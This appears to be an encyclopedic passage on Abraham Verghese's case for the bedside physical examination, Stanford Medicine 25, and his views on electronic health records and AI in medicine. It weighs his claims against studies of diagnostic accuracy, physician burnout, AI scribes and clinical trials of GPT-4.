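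Verghese blamed teachers of medicine, including himself, rather than the machines. "The fault is ours," he wrote, in a passage quoted by White in *Don't let 'iPatient' detract from hands-on medicine, Stanford author/educator urges* (2009). Students copy their seniors, who spend their days at the computer. American medical schools also let students graduate without a serious test of their bedside skills, which he compared to licensing pilots who had never flown with an examiner. He recommended requiring doctors to pass such a test, as Canada did.

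Verghese also argued that good examiners order fewer unnecessary scans. He wrote that American hospitals work from a menu without prices, so doctors "can order filet mignon at every meal". His claim about scans is plausible, but he presented it as a belief, not a measured result.

*Required Reading* (2008), a post on NEJM's own blog, said the phenomenon the essay described would be all too familiar to doctors in teaching hospitals. A Polish medical journal published a translation, *Szok kulturowy*, in 2010. *Can the Physical Examination Save Us From the Technology-Induced Dehumanization of Medicine?*, a Society of Hospital Medicine blog post, called Verghese's observations about computers and the doctor's relationship with the patient "salient and powerful". But it saw nothing wrong with the computer portal itself, which it considered far better than carrying a pager and hunting for laboratory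 results and consultants' notes.

### The examination as a way of finding disease

Verghese claims that the physical examination finds disease and that it also works as a ritual that builds trust. These claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

He gave an example of the first in a lecture at the University of Utah, *Two Souls Intertwined* (2012). A man comes in with a cough and a hoarse voice. The doctor notices that his left eyelid droops slightly and his left pupil is smaller than the right. The nerves that widen the pupil run from the brain down the spinal cord, out near the top of the chest and back up the neck to the eye. A tumour at the top of the left lung can interrupt them. It can also damage a nerve to the voice box that loops through the chest, which would explain the hoarseness. The doctor therefore suspects lung cancer before ordering a scan,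 based on a sign the patient had not noticed.

Most signs are less dramatic and only shift the odds of disease. In *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine* (2025), a chapter in *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, Verghese and Steven McGee measure the shift with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the proportion of people with a disease who have the sign, divided by the proportion of similar people without the disease who have it. The doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the examination by the ratio to get the odds afterwards, so a sign with a ratio of 1 is useless.

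Ascites, or fluid in the abdomen, is a good test case because one of Verghese's critics has singled it out. About 29 in 100 patients with a swollen belly have it, so the odds are 29 to 71. To check for a fluid wave, the doctor taps one side of the belly and feels for a ripple on the other, while a helper presses a hand along the middle to stop fat from carrying the tap across. A fluid wave has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 145 to 71, or a probability of about 67%. The absence of oedema (swelling of the tissues, often visible at the ankles) has a ratio of 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 8% from the same starting odds.

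Doctors also disagree about what they see and feel. Verghese and McGee report agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two observers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For raised neck veins, a sign of heart trouble, studies have found values from 0.08 to 0.71. For radiologists looking for a patch of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, the values are only 0.38 to 0.58, so a scan is not automatically more objective than a physical examination. Verghese and McGee also acknowledge that some traditional techniques are too unreliable to keep, including tapping to estimate the size of the liver.

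Physical examination is most useful where no scan can replace it. Doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease and most rashes mainly by looking. In emergency room patients with severe, continuing dizziness, three checks of eye movement can show that a stroke is very unlikely (likelihood ratio 0.02). The AHRQ PSNet essay on evidence-based examination also uses dizziness to show how accurate physical signs can be.

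### The examination as ritual

The second claim comes from anthropology. A patient tells a stranger secrets, undresses and allows the stranger to touch them, in a room furnished unlike any at home. Verghese thinks this has all the features of a ritual, and that rituals change people's relationships with one another. In *The Bedside Evaluation* (2011), Verghese, Brady and colleagues argued that doctors who go straight to tests risk losing a ritual that can strengthen their relationship with the patient.

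His favourite evidence is the case of an old woman whose nursing home sent her to hospital after a possible seizure. By morning she was back to normal, her scan was clear and the team wanted to send her home. A resident warned Verghese that the woman's daughter, a lawyer, was angry about this. He introduced himself, asked some more questions and tested the woman's strength, reflexes, sensation and coordination in front of her daughter. When he then explained that all was well and that they were thinking of sending her back that day, the daughter said, "Okay."

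Verghese points out that the scan gave more information than his examination could have, and concludes that the daughter needed to see him examine her mother. He may well be right, but she had also just received a senior doctor's full attention and a clear explanation, and those alone might have won her over.

In the same lecture, Verghese describes a case in which technology reassured a patient when his doctor's daily visits had not. In El Paso he treated a young labourer for a liver abscess caused by a parasite. The man's fever fell, but he still looked frightened every day, and nothing the doctors told him helped. He was relieved when Verghese showed him two scans of his own liver, taken before and after treatment. Verghese concludes that hospitals should show patients their own scans.

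He and McGee also cite placebo research showing that the setting and the healer's manner have measurable effects without any drug. They warn that a clumsy or indifferent examination could do harm in the same way. The ritual depends partly on the first claim. Patients find an examination reassuring because they assume the doctor is learning something from it, so a doctor who performed one purely for show would be deceiving them.

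### Stanford Medicine 25

At Stanford, Verghese launched Stanford Medicine 25, a programme built around 25 physical examination skills. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Abraham C. Verghese* describes it as a programme for interns (first-year residents). According to the Heinz Awards profile, Stanford medical students must perform all 25 examinations on every patient, though this sounds like an exaggeration.

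Verghese compares learning to examine a patient to learning a craft and says that nobody can pick it up from a website. A teacher demonstrates on a patient, watches the student try and corrects the student's hands. Without this supervision, a student testing for a fluid wave in the abdomen may forget to have a helper press a hand on the patient's belly, feel a ripple travelling through fat and report fluid that isn't there. Students also copy bad habits, so a senior doctor who never carries a reflex hammer will produce students who don't carry one.

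Stanford Magazine reported on one of his rounds in 2008. An elderly woman lay moaning and unresponsive, and doctors had been discussing an exotic diagnosis. Verghese lifted both her arms, let go and showed the students that one drifted down much faster than the other. A difference between the two sides suggests a problem in the brain, and he suspected a stroke. Her husband then remembered that she had become confused on the afternoon doctors at another hospital put a tube into one of her large veins. Verghese took the students to radiology to check, and the brain scan supported his suspicion. His professor in Madras had taught him to use chest X-rays the same way, to check what he had found at the bedside.

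Some evidence suggests that such teaching works. I.M. Matters' *Bringing medicine back to the bedside* (2018) describes a bedside curriculum, separate from Stanford's, run by a Dr. Garibaldi. Interns who took it did significantly better on a validated test of heart examination than interns who had not yet taken it. This result concerns doctors' skill and doesn't show whether their patients did better. Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016) acknowledges that nobody had studied how much improving these skills would help.

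### Errors blamed on poor examination

Verghese tried to show what happens when doctors skip the physical examination. For *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (2015), Verghese, Charlton and colleagues asked doctors for cases in which a poor examination had caused trouble, and collected 208. In 63%, nobody had done the relevant examination. In another 14%, a doctor found the sign but misread it, and in 11% the doctor missed the sign or did not look for it.

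In some of the cases, doctors missed a gunshot wound in an emergency room, a watch battery in a child's navel and a pregnancy they had mistaken for constipation. One patient with chest pain had a tube threaded into the heart's arteries for an X-ray study before anyone noticed the shingles rash. The diagnosis was late or missed in 76% of the cases, though Stanford Health Care's interview *The Importance of the Physical Exam* gives 65%. Treatment caused complications in 4%. Closer attention to the skin, abdomen, groin and genitals might have prevented half of the reported oversights.

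The cases came from an open survey that the researchers circulated by e-mail and social media between February and June 2011. According to Stanford Health Care, they sent it to 5,000 physicians. The doctors who answered had an error to report, and people remember shocking cases better than dull ones, so the 63% is a share of the errors that doctors remembered and chose to report. It doesn't measure how often doctors skip an examination or how often skipping one hurts a patient. Verghese and McGee acknowledge this in their chapter, calling the cases "physician-reported anecdotes".

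Broader research suggests the same. In *Diagnostic Errors and the Bedside Clinical Examination* (2018), Clark, Derakhshan and Desai cite systematic reviews in which inadequate history-taking and examination accounted for more diagnostic errors than any other cause. But they found that the research used inconsistent methods and included too few studies in real clinics. Also, if most of those errors came from poor history-taking, which means questioning the patient, doctors could prevent them without a physical examination.

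### Robert Goodman's objection

Robert Goodman, a physician, made much the same point in the journal *Academic Medicine* in 2010. He noted that doctors have lamented lost clinical skills for centuries. He agreed that they should spend more time at the bedside, but he wanted them to spend it talking to their patients rather than "divining for ascitic fluid (ultrasound is better)".

Like Goodman, Robert Wachter, a former chairman of the American Board of Internal Medicine, also had doubts. He told KFF Health News that he shared Verghese's concern about declining skills but wasn't sure that "restoring the physical exam of yore" was the solution. Training time is limited, and he thought other uses of it might be more valuable.

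Goodman is right about ascites. A doctor who diagnoses it from a fluid wave alone will be wrong about a third of the time, so planning treatment requires an ultrasound. The bedside signs are more useful for deciding which patients can wait for one.

Verghese and four colleagues made their case in *The Road Back to the Bedside*, published in *JAMA* in 2020. He and McGee recommend that article at the end of their chapter, which also contains a good answer to Goodman. They write that percussion was "the ultrasound of its day". Its inventor, Leopold Auenbrugger, was an innkeeper's son who had watched his father tap wine casks to find out how full they were. Doctors then added the stethoscope, the reflex hammer and the blood pressure cuff, and pocket ultrasound is the latest instrument. A doctor who brings the probe to the bedside gets the better test and still spends the time with the patient.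 Garibaldi's programme has added an ultrasound station to its practical test of examination skills.

This answers Goodman's point about accuracy but not his point about time, because doctors learning to use an ultrasound probe could spend that time learning to listen. *A Very Tepid Defense of the Physical Exam*, written for the website Sensible Medicine by a physician who admits to listening to hearts through T-shirts, suggests one reason to keep teaching the old skills. As doctors expect less of the examination, they get worse at it, which makes it less useful. If that is right, studies of today's doctors may underestimate what a well-taught examiner could find.

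### Presence and the five practices

Verghese's research at Presence has been closer to Goodman's concerns. His group defines presence as a clinician's deliberate awareness, focus and attention, aimed at understanding the patient. In a 2020 *JAMA* study, Donna Zulman, Verghese and ten colleagues looked for practices that would encourage it.

The researchers reviewed 73 studies of ways to improve how doctors and patients interact. They observed 27 visits at three primary care clinics and interviewed 10 physicians and 27 patients. They also interviewed 30 people outside medicine whose work involves intense personal contact, such as firefighters, chaplains and social workers. From this they identified 31 possible practices, which they narrowed to 13.

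A panel of 14 researchers, clinicians, patients, carers and health-system leaders then rated the 13 over three rounds. They scored each from −4 to +4 on its likely effect on patients, its likely effect on clinicians and how practical it would be. Eight passed, and the researchers combined them into five recommendations:

- Prepare with intention, by pausing to focus before greeting the patient.
- Listen intently and completely, which includes sitting down, leaning forward and not interrupting.
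- Agree on what matters most, by finding out what the patient cares about and putting it on the agenda.
- Connect with the patient's story, including the circumstances that affect their health.
- Explore emotional cues, by noticing and naming what the patient seems to feel.

None of the five practices that Verghese's own group recommends for connecting with patients involves examining the patient. The study was about communication, so it did not test the physical examination. Still, these practices are the kind of thing Goodman wanted doctors to spend their time on.

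The scores reflect what the panel expected to work, and Zulman and her co-authors said the effects of the five practices still needed testing. In 2022 the group published a version for doctors treating Black patients. The additions include having doctors reflect on their own biases as they prepare. That project, which had 112 participants in four American cities, also relied on interviews and discussion groups and did not measure whether patients fared better.

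### Honours

In 2011 Verghese's peers elected him to the Institute of Medicine, a national body that advises on health policy. In 2014 he won the Heinz Award for Arts and Humanities, which recognised his writing and his teaching that doctors can bring healing even when they have no cure.

In September 2016, President Obama presented him with the 2015 National Humanities Medal (National Endowment for the Humanities, *President Obama Awards 2015 National Humanities Medal*, 2016), so biographies give both years. The White House thanked him in its citation, reproduced by *Humanities*, "for reminding us that the patient is the center of the medical enterprise". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2022, under medical sciences rather than literature. In 2023 he received a Guggenheim Fellowship, which gives scholars and artists time for their own work.

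Harvard gave Verghese an honorary doctorate in May 2025. It was at least his seventh, and the first came from Swarthmore College in 2001. He also gave the commencement speech. The Trump administration had by then frozen much of Harvard's federal research money and was trying to stop the university from enrolling foreign students. Verghese, who had come to America as a foreign medical graduate, praised Harvard and its president, Alan Garber, a former Stanford colleague, for resisting.

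## His views on computers and AI in medicine

Verghese's argument for bedside medicine assumes that doctors have time for it, and he blames the electronic health record for taking much of that time away. Hospitals and clinics use this computer system to keep notes, orders, results and billing data. The share of US acute care hospitals using one rose from 9% in 2008 to 96% by 2021, according to Lyon (2025), in *Electronic health records, the device paradigm, and the need for engagement*. Verghese treated the record as a warning when he began to write about AI.

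### Clerical work and burnout

In a keynote talk to the American Medical Association (AMA), Verghese said that doctors spend up to two hours entering data for every hour with patients, and then answer email in the evening. "We are basically the highest paid clerical workers in the world," he said (Garvey, *AI cannot—and must not—replace the physician’s caring touch*). In an earlier AMA talk, he called this the "4,000-clicks-a-day problem" and said it was the main reason doctors were unhappy (Parks, 2016, *Dr. Abraham Verghese on how computers steal time with patients*). He added, presumably joking, that one aspirin takes 16 clicks and two take 32.

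The 4,000 probably comes from a 2013 study of emergency doctors, described in Scientific American's *Electronic Health Records and Doctor Burnout*. Over a ten-hour shift, the doctors spent 28% of their time with patients and 43% entering data, or about an hour and a half of data entry for each hour with patients. Verghese's two hours therefore looks like the high end of the range. Doctors in outpatient clinics also typically spend more time at the computer than face to face with patients, and two-thirds of their computer time goes on writing notes, according to Warraich, Califf and Krumholz (2018), in *The digital transformation of medicine can revitalize the patient-clinician relationship*.

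Verghese links work on the electronic health record directly to burnout, which he describes as emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation and a sense of low accomplishment. "It happens one keystroke at a time," he told the AMA. In AAMCNews' *Erosion of the doctor-patient visit* (2023), he said that wellness schemes and Starbucks cards would not help unless the work changed. A federal health research agency lists the record as one of five major causes of burnout, alongside family responsibilities, time pressure, chaotic workplaces and little control over the pace of work, so putting the record first is Verghese's own judgment, though many doctors might agree. In a survey of 15,285 physicians that Warraich and colleagues cite, most thought the record slowed them down and cut their time with patients.

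He made the complaint most personally in a May 2018 essay for *The New York Times Magazine* about going to an emergency room with an asthma attack while travelling. The nurse came in regularly, but mainly to attend to the screen on the wall, and she had her back to him when she asked him to rate his difficulty breathing from 1 to 10. "I received care but did not feel cared for," he wrote.

Verghese does not want to go back to paper records. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *How Tech Can Turn Doctors into Clerical Workers*, he credited electronic records in the essay with reducing medication errors, making notes legible and bringing laboratory results and scans together. He objected that their designers had never understood the rituals of care or how doctors and nurses would use them. As in *Culture shock*, he also blamed his own profession, and he later told AAMCNews that he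 feels "immensely guilty" when he sees residents at their computers.

He had earlier complained that the record did too little with the data it held. In *Evolutionary Pressures on the Electronic Health Record*, Zulman, Shah and Verghese imagined a 55-year-old woman of Asian heritage with asthma and newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some blood pressure drugs can trigger asthma, and there may be no randomised trial in people like her. They wanted the record to find similar patients, check how those patients had fared on each type of drug and suggest a treatment.

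### Errors in the record

Verghese also thinks the record misleads doctors. He told the AMA that every drop-down box for the physical examination is filled in, so the examination looks complete even when nobody has done it. He and a co-author, Chi, described the "flipped patient", whom a student first meets on the screen. The student no longer needs to ask what brought the patient to hospital, because the record already lists the problem and a preliminary diagnosis. A mistake can then pass from one note to the next as "chart lore".

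Lyon gives an example from Steven McGee, Verghese's co-author on the *Harrison's* chapter. A man came to an emergency room with a swollen belly and legs. His record listed end-stage cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, for which he had been in hospital three times in six weeks. The doctor noticed the veins in the man's neck flicking inwards twice with each heartbeat. This pointed to constrictive pericarditis, in which scar tissue encases the heart. The heart cannot fill properly, so blood backs up and fluid collects in the belly and legs, much as it does in cirrhosis. He needed surgery on the tissue around his heart.

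Lyon builds on Verghese's emergency-room story with an idea from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Central heating supplies warmth at once and without effort, but a household with a fireplace had to cut wood, tend the fire and gather round it. Lyon thinks the electronic record similarly lets doctors get information about patients without engaging with them. He considers the objection that careless doctors are at fault, not software, and replies that hospitals have left doctors little choice but to spend most of their time at the screen. That reply is fair, but it is an argument against how hospitals use the record more than against having one. Lyon leaves open whether AI will free doctors to pay attention to patients or give them more reasons not to.

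### His proposals for AI

In January 2018, Verghese, the medical data specialist Nigam Shah and the cardiologist Robert Harrington published *What This Computer Needs Is a Physician* in *JAMA*. They argued that AI will always need doctors' guidance to improve care. Companies had developed electronic medical records with little help from doctors, and the three did not want that to happen again with AI. They proposed that the machine make the predictions, as long as it had proved more accurate than doctors, while "the human explains and decides on action", in a passage quoted in Stanford Medicine 25's *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Patient Care*.

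Their example, which Fierce Healthcare reported, was life expectancy. Doctors tend to overestimate how long a patient will live, and a model trained on a large amount of data can do better. But a more accurate estimate is not enough to decide whether a particular patient should have another round of treatment or go home, because the doctor also has to know the patient's circumstances and wishes. The three also hoped that AI would leave doctors more time with patients, and that doctors would use it to observe patients more closely and record what they saw more accurately.

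In December 2018 Verghese and Sonoo Thadaney Israni, the executive director of Stanford's Presence centre, published a second *JAMA* essay, *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether AI could help doctors be kinder as well as more accurate. They ended by challenging computer scientists to invent tools that help clinicians care for patients, a passage quoted in Health Populi's *Deep human interactions the antidote to more AI in health care* (2019). In a podcast described in Hansen's *Can artificial intelligence help doctors with the human side of medicine?* (2018), Verghese suggested that AI could draw on earlier visits, social media and other sources to tell doctors, before they walked into the room, who the patient was, what mattered to the patient and who was close to them.

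This fits poorly with his complaint about the flipped patient. A doctor who reads an AI portrait at the door still meets the patient on a screen first, and may be less inclined to ask questions. Many patients would also dislike learning that the hospital had searched their social media. Warraich and colleagues proposed gathering even more personal data, including signs of mood from phones and voices, but insisted on full permission from patients. Israni warned in the podcast that developers who measure only what is easy to measure can produce a neat algorithm that makes inequality worse.

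Verghese took up that problem with Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who studies AI. Their editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, *Planning for the Known Unknown* (Chen and Verghese, 2020), begins with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If doctors judge independently and each has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority vote of three doctors will be right about 65% of the time, and that of 101 doctors about 98%. An algorithm that learns from thousands of doctors seems to offer a similar gain.

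The theorem does not help when the voters share the same mistake, which is what worried Chen and Verghese. Amazon abandoned an algorithm for screening job applicants because it had learned to prefer men, probably from the company's past hiring. An insurer's algorithm was more likely to offer extra help to white patients than to equally sick Black patients. Chen and Verghese call these "data problems" rather than algorithm problems, but that is only partly true of the insurer. Somebody chose to have its algorithm predict which patients would be expensive, and expense is a poor measure of illness where Black patients have had less access to care.

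The editorial is more even-handed about doctors than the 2018 article. Chen and Verghese point out that clinicians cannot guarantee fairness or accuracy either. They ask who would be legally responsible for the decision of a "black box", an algorithm whose workings nobody can inspect. But they add that doctors already prescribe acetaminophen without fully knowing how it works. They conclude that every medical algorithm will have unintended consequences and that developers should plan to look for them.

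By then Verghese was also discussing AI on Medscape's *Medicine and the Machine*, a podcast he hosted with the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a January 2020 episode they talked about how AI might bring time and presence back to patient care. The series ended in November 2023.

### Whether AI needs a doctor's judgment

The claim that AI will always need a physician could mean that a doctor improves its answers, or that a doctor should make the final decision. Trials can test whether doctors improve the answers, and early results are not encouraging.

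In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo, Chen and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors. Half could use GPT-4, a large language model of the kind that runs chatbots, along with their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 gave the doctors almost no benefit, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

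Doctors working with AI did better in a second trial by much the same group. NEJM Clinician reports that 92 clinicians worked through five complex cases, which tested decisions about treatment as well as diagnosis, and that those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In Stanford Medicine's *Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine* (2026), Chen attributes this pattern to bias and automation errors. A doctor may cling to a first impression when the AI is right, or follow the AI when it is wrong.

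GPT-4 is now an old model. In October 2026 two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, wrote in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). The 2018 article was right that the machine would predict better. It was less accurate in leaving explanation to the human, since a chatbot can now explain a diagnosis to a patient in ordinary language, though the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

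However, these trials used written cases, a limitation that helps Verghese's argument. Somebody had already questioned and examined each patient and decided which findings to include. An AI reading the record of McGee's patient would have found cirrhosis mentioned three times and nothing about the veins in his neck. It might still have suspected a heart problem, but it could not have seen the veins. NEJM Clinician also warns that language models still give confident, made-up answers when they should indicate uncertainty. So the evidence that a doctor is needed to examine the patient is stronger than the evidence that one is needed to work out the diagnosis afterwards.

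Parsons and Rodman defend the doctor's role on other grounds. They argue that however accurate AI becomes, a human must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome. Diagnostic scores cannot refute this claim, because it is about who ought to be responsible. But trials can show whether doctors who overrule an AI make more mistakes than the AI would have made. If they do, some patients will be worse off because a human made the final decision. That trade-off does not arise in Verghese's 2018 article, which assumed that human judgment would lead to better decisions.

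### Whether AI gives doctors more time

Verghese hopes that AI will free up time for patients. Many clinics now use an AI scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the note for the doctor to correct. *SWOT Analysis of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes a study of 1,430 clinicians at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Emory in Atlanta. The share reporting burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days with a scribe, and the improvement persisted at 84 days.

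A fall that large would support Verghese's view that clerical work causes burnout. But the researchers compared clinicians' answers before and after they used the scribe, without a control group, and most did not return the follow-up surveys. Those who liked the scribe may have been more likely to reply.

A randomised trial found a smaller time saving. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. For a doctor who writes notes for two hours a day, that is about 11 minutes a day.

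Other uses of AI save little time or none. In *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*, a Stanford doctor whose clinic uses AI to draft replies to patients told Scientific American that the drafts were "not an immense time-saver", though they made finding the right words less of a burden. In the trial with 92 clinicians, those using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer on each case.

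Doctors may therefore feel better mainly because they can look at the patient while the computer takes notes, even if they finish work at nearly the same hour. That would still be a gain by Verghese's standards, since the nurse's turned back was what upset him in the emergency room. Employers decide whether any saved minutes go to patients, and they could use them to book more appointments instead. Verghese told AAMCNews that financial incentives for testing and efficiency were "robbing time" from patients, and a scribe does not change those incentives. In a 2026 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Topol still wrote that freeing doctors from their screens "could" bring back their presence.

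### Touch and care

Verghese is firmest about the need for doctors to touch their patients. He told the AMA that a surgical patient expects the doctor to examine the abdomen even when a scan is clear, because the scan is "not personal to the patient, compared to your touching". His best example is a house call on a man with AIDS who was barely conscious and hours from death. Not knowing what else to do, Verghese felt his pulse and looked at his pupils. The man then began to unbutton his shirt so that Verghese could use the stethoscope.

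No chatbot trial addresses a scene like that, but researchers have tested whether words from a machine can make people feel cared for. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues asked more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system to rate replies to patients' messages. On a five-point scale for feeling cared for, the panel rated replies drafted by AI 0.43 points higher than those by clinicians. People were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply than when told that a clinician had.

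That result shows that something other than a human can make a patient feel cared for, at least in writing. Warraich and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that virtual nurses might sometimes do this better than humans, for example with patients who find medical information hard to understand. Verghese's own story also shows that having a human in the room is not enough, because he did not feel cared for even though his nurse was there.

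Verghese could answer that being cared for is more than feeling cared for. Lyon draws on the ethics of care, in which a clinician's attitudes and intentions matter as well as their actions. On that view, a kind message from a system that has no concern for the patient is not care, even if the patient prefers it. This is a moral position that cannot be settled by ratings, but it would be hard to defend to a patient who has no doctor to see and finds the message comforting.

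His public appearances since 2025 show no clear change in these views. A CNN report by Ebrahimji before his 2025 Harvard speech described him as an advocate of "human touch over technology", which makes him sound more opposed to machines than his articles do. In July 2026, Paulsen cited him in *In the Age of AI, Bedside Physical Exam Skills Matter More Than Ever* on Stanford Medicine 25's website. The title states the programme's argument, which fits what he has written since 2018. He does not appear to have published a detailed response to the trials in which AI did better than doctors.
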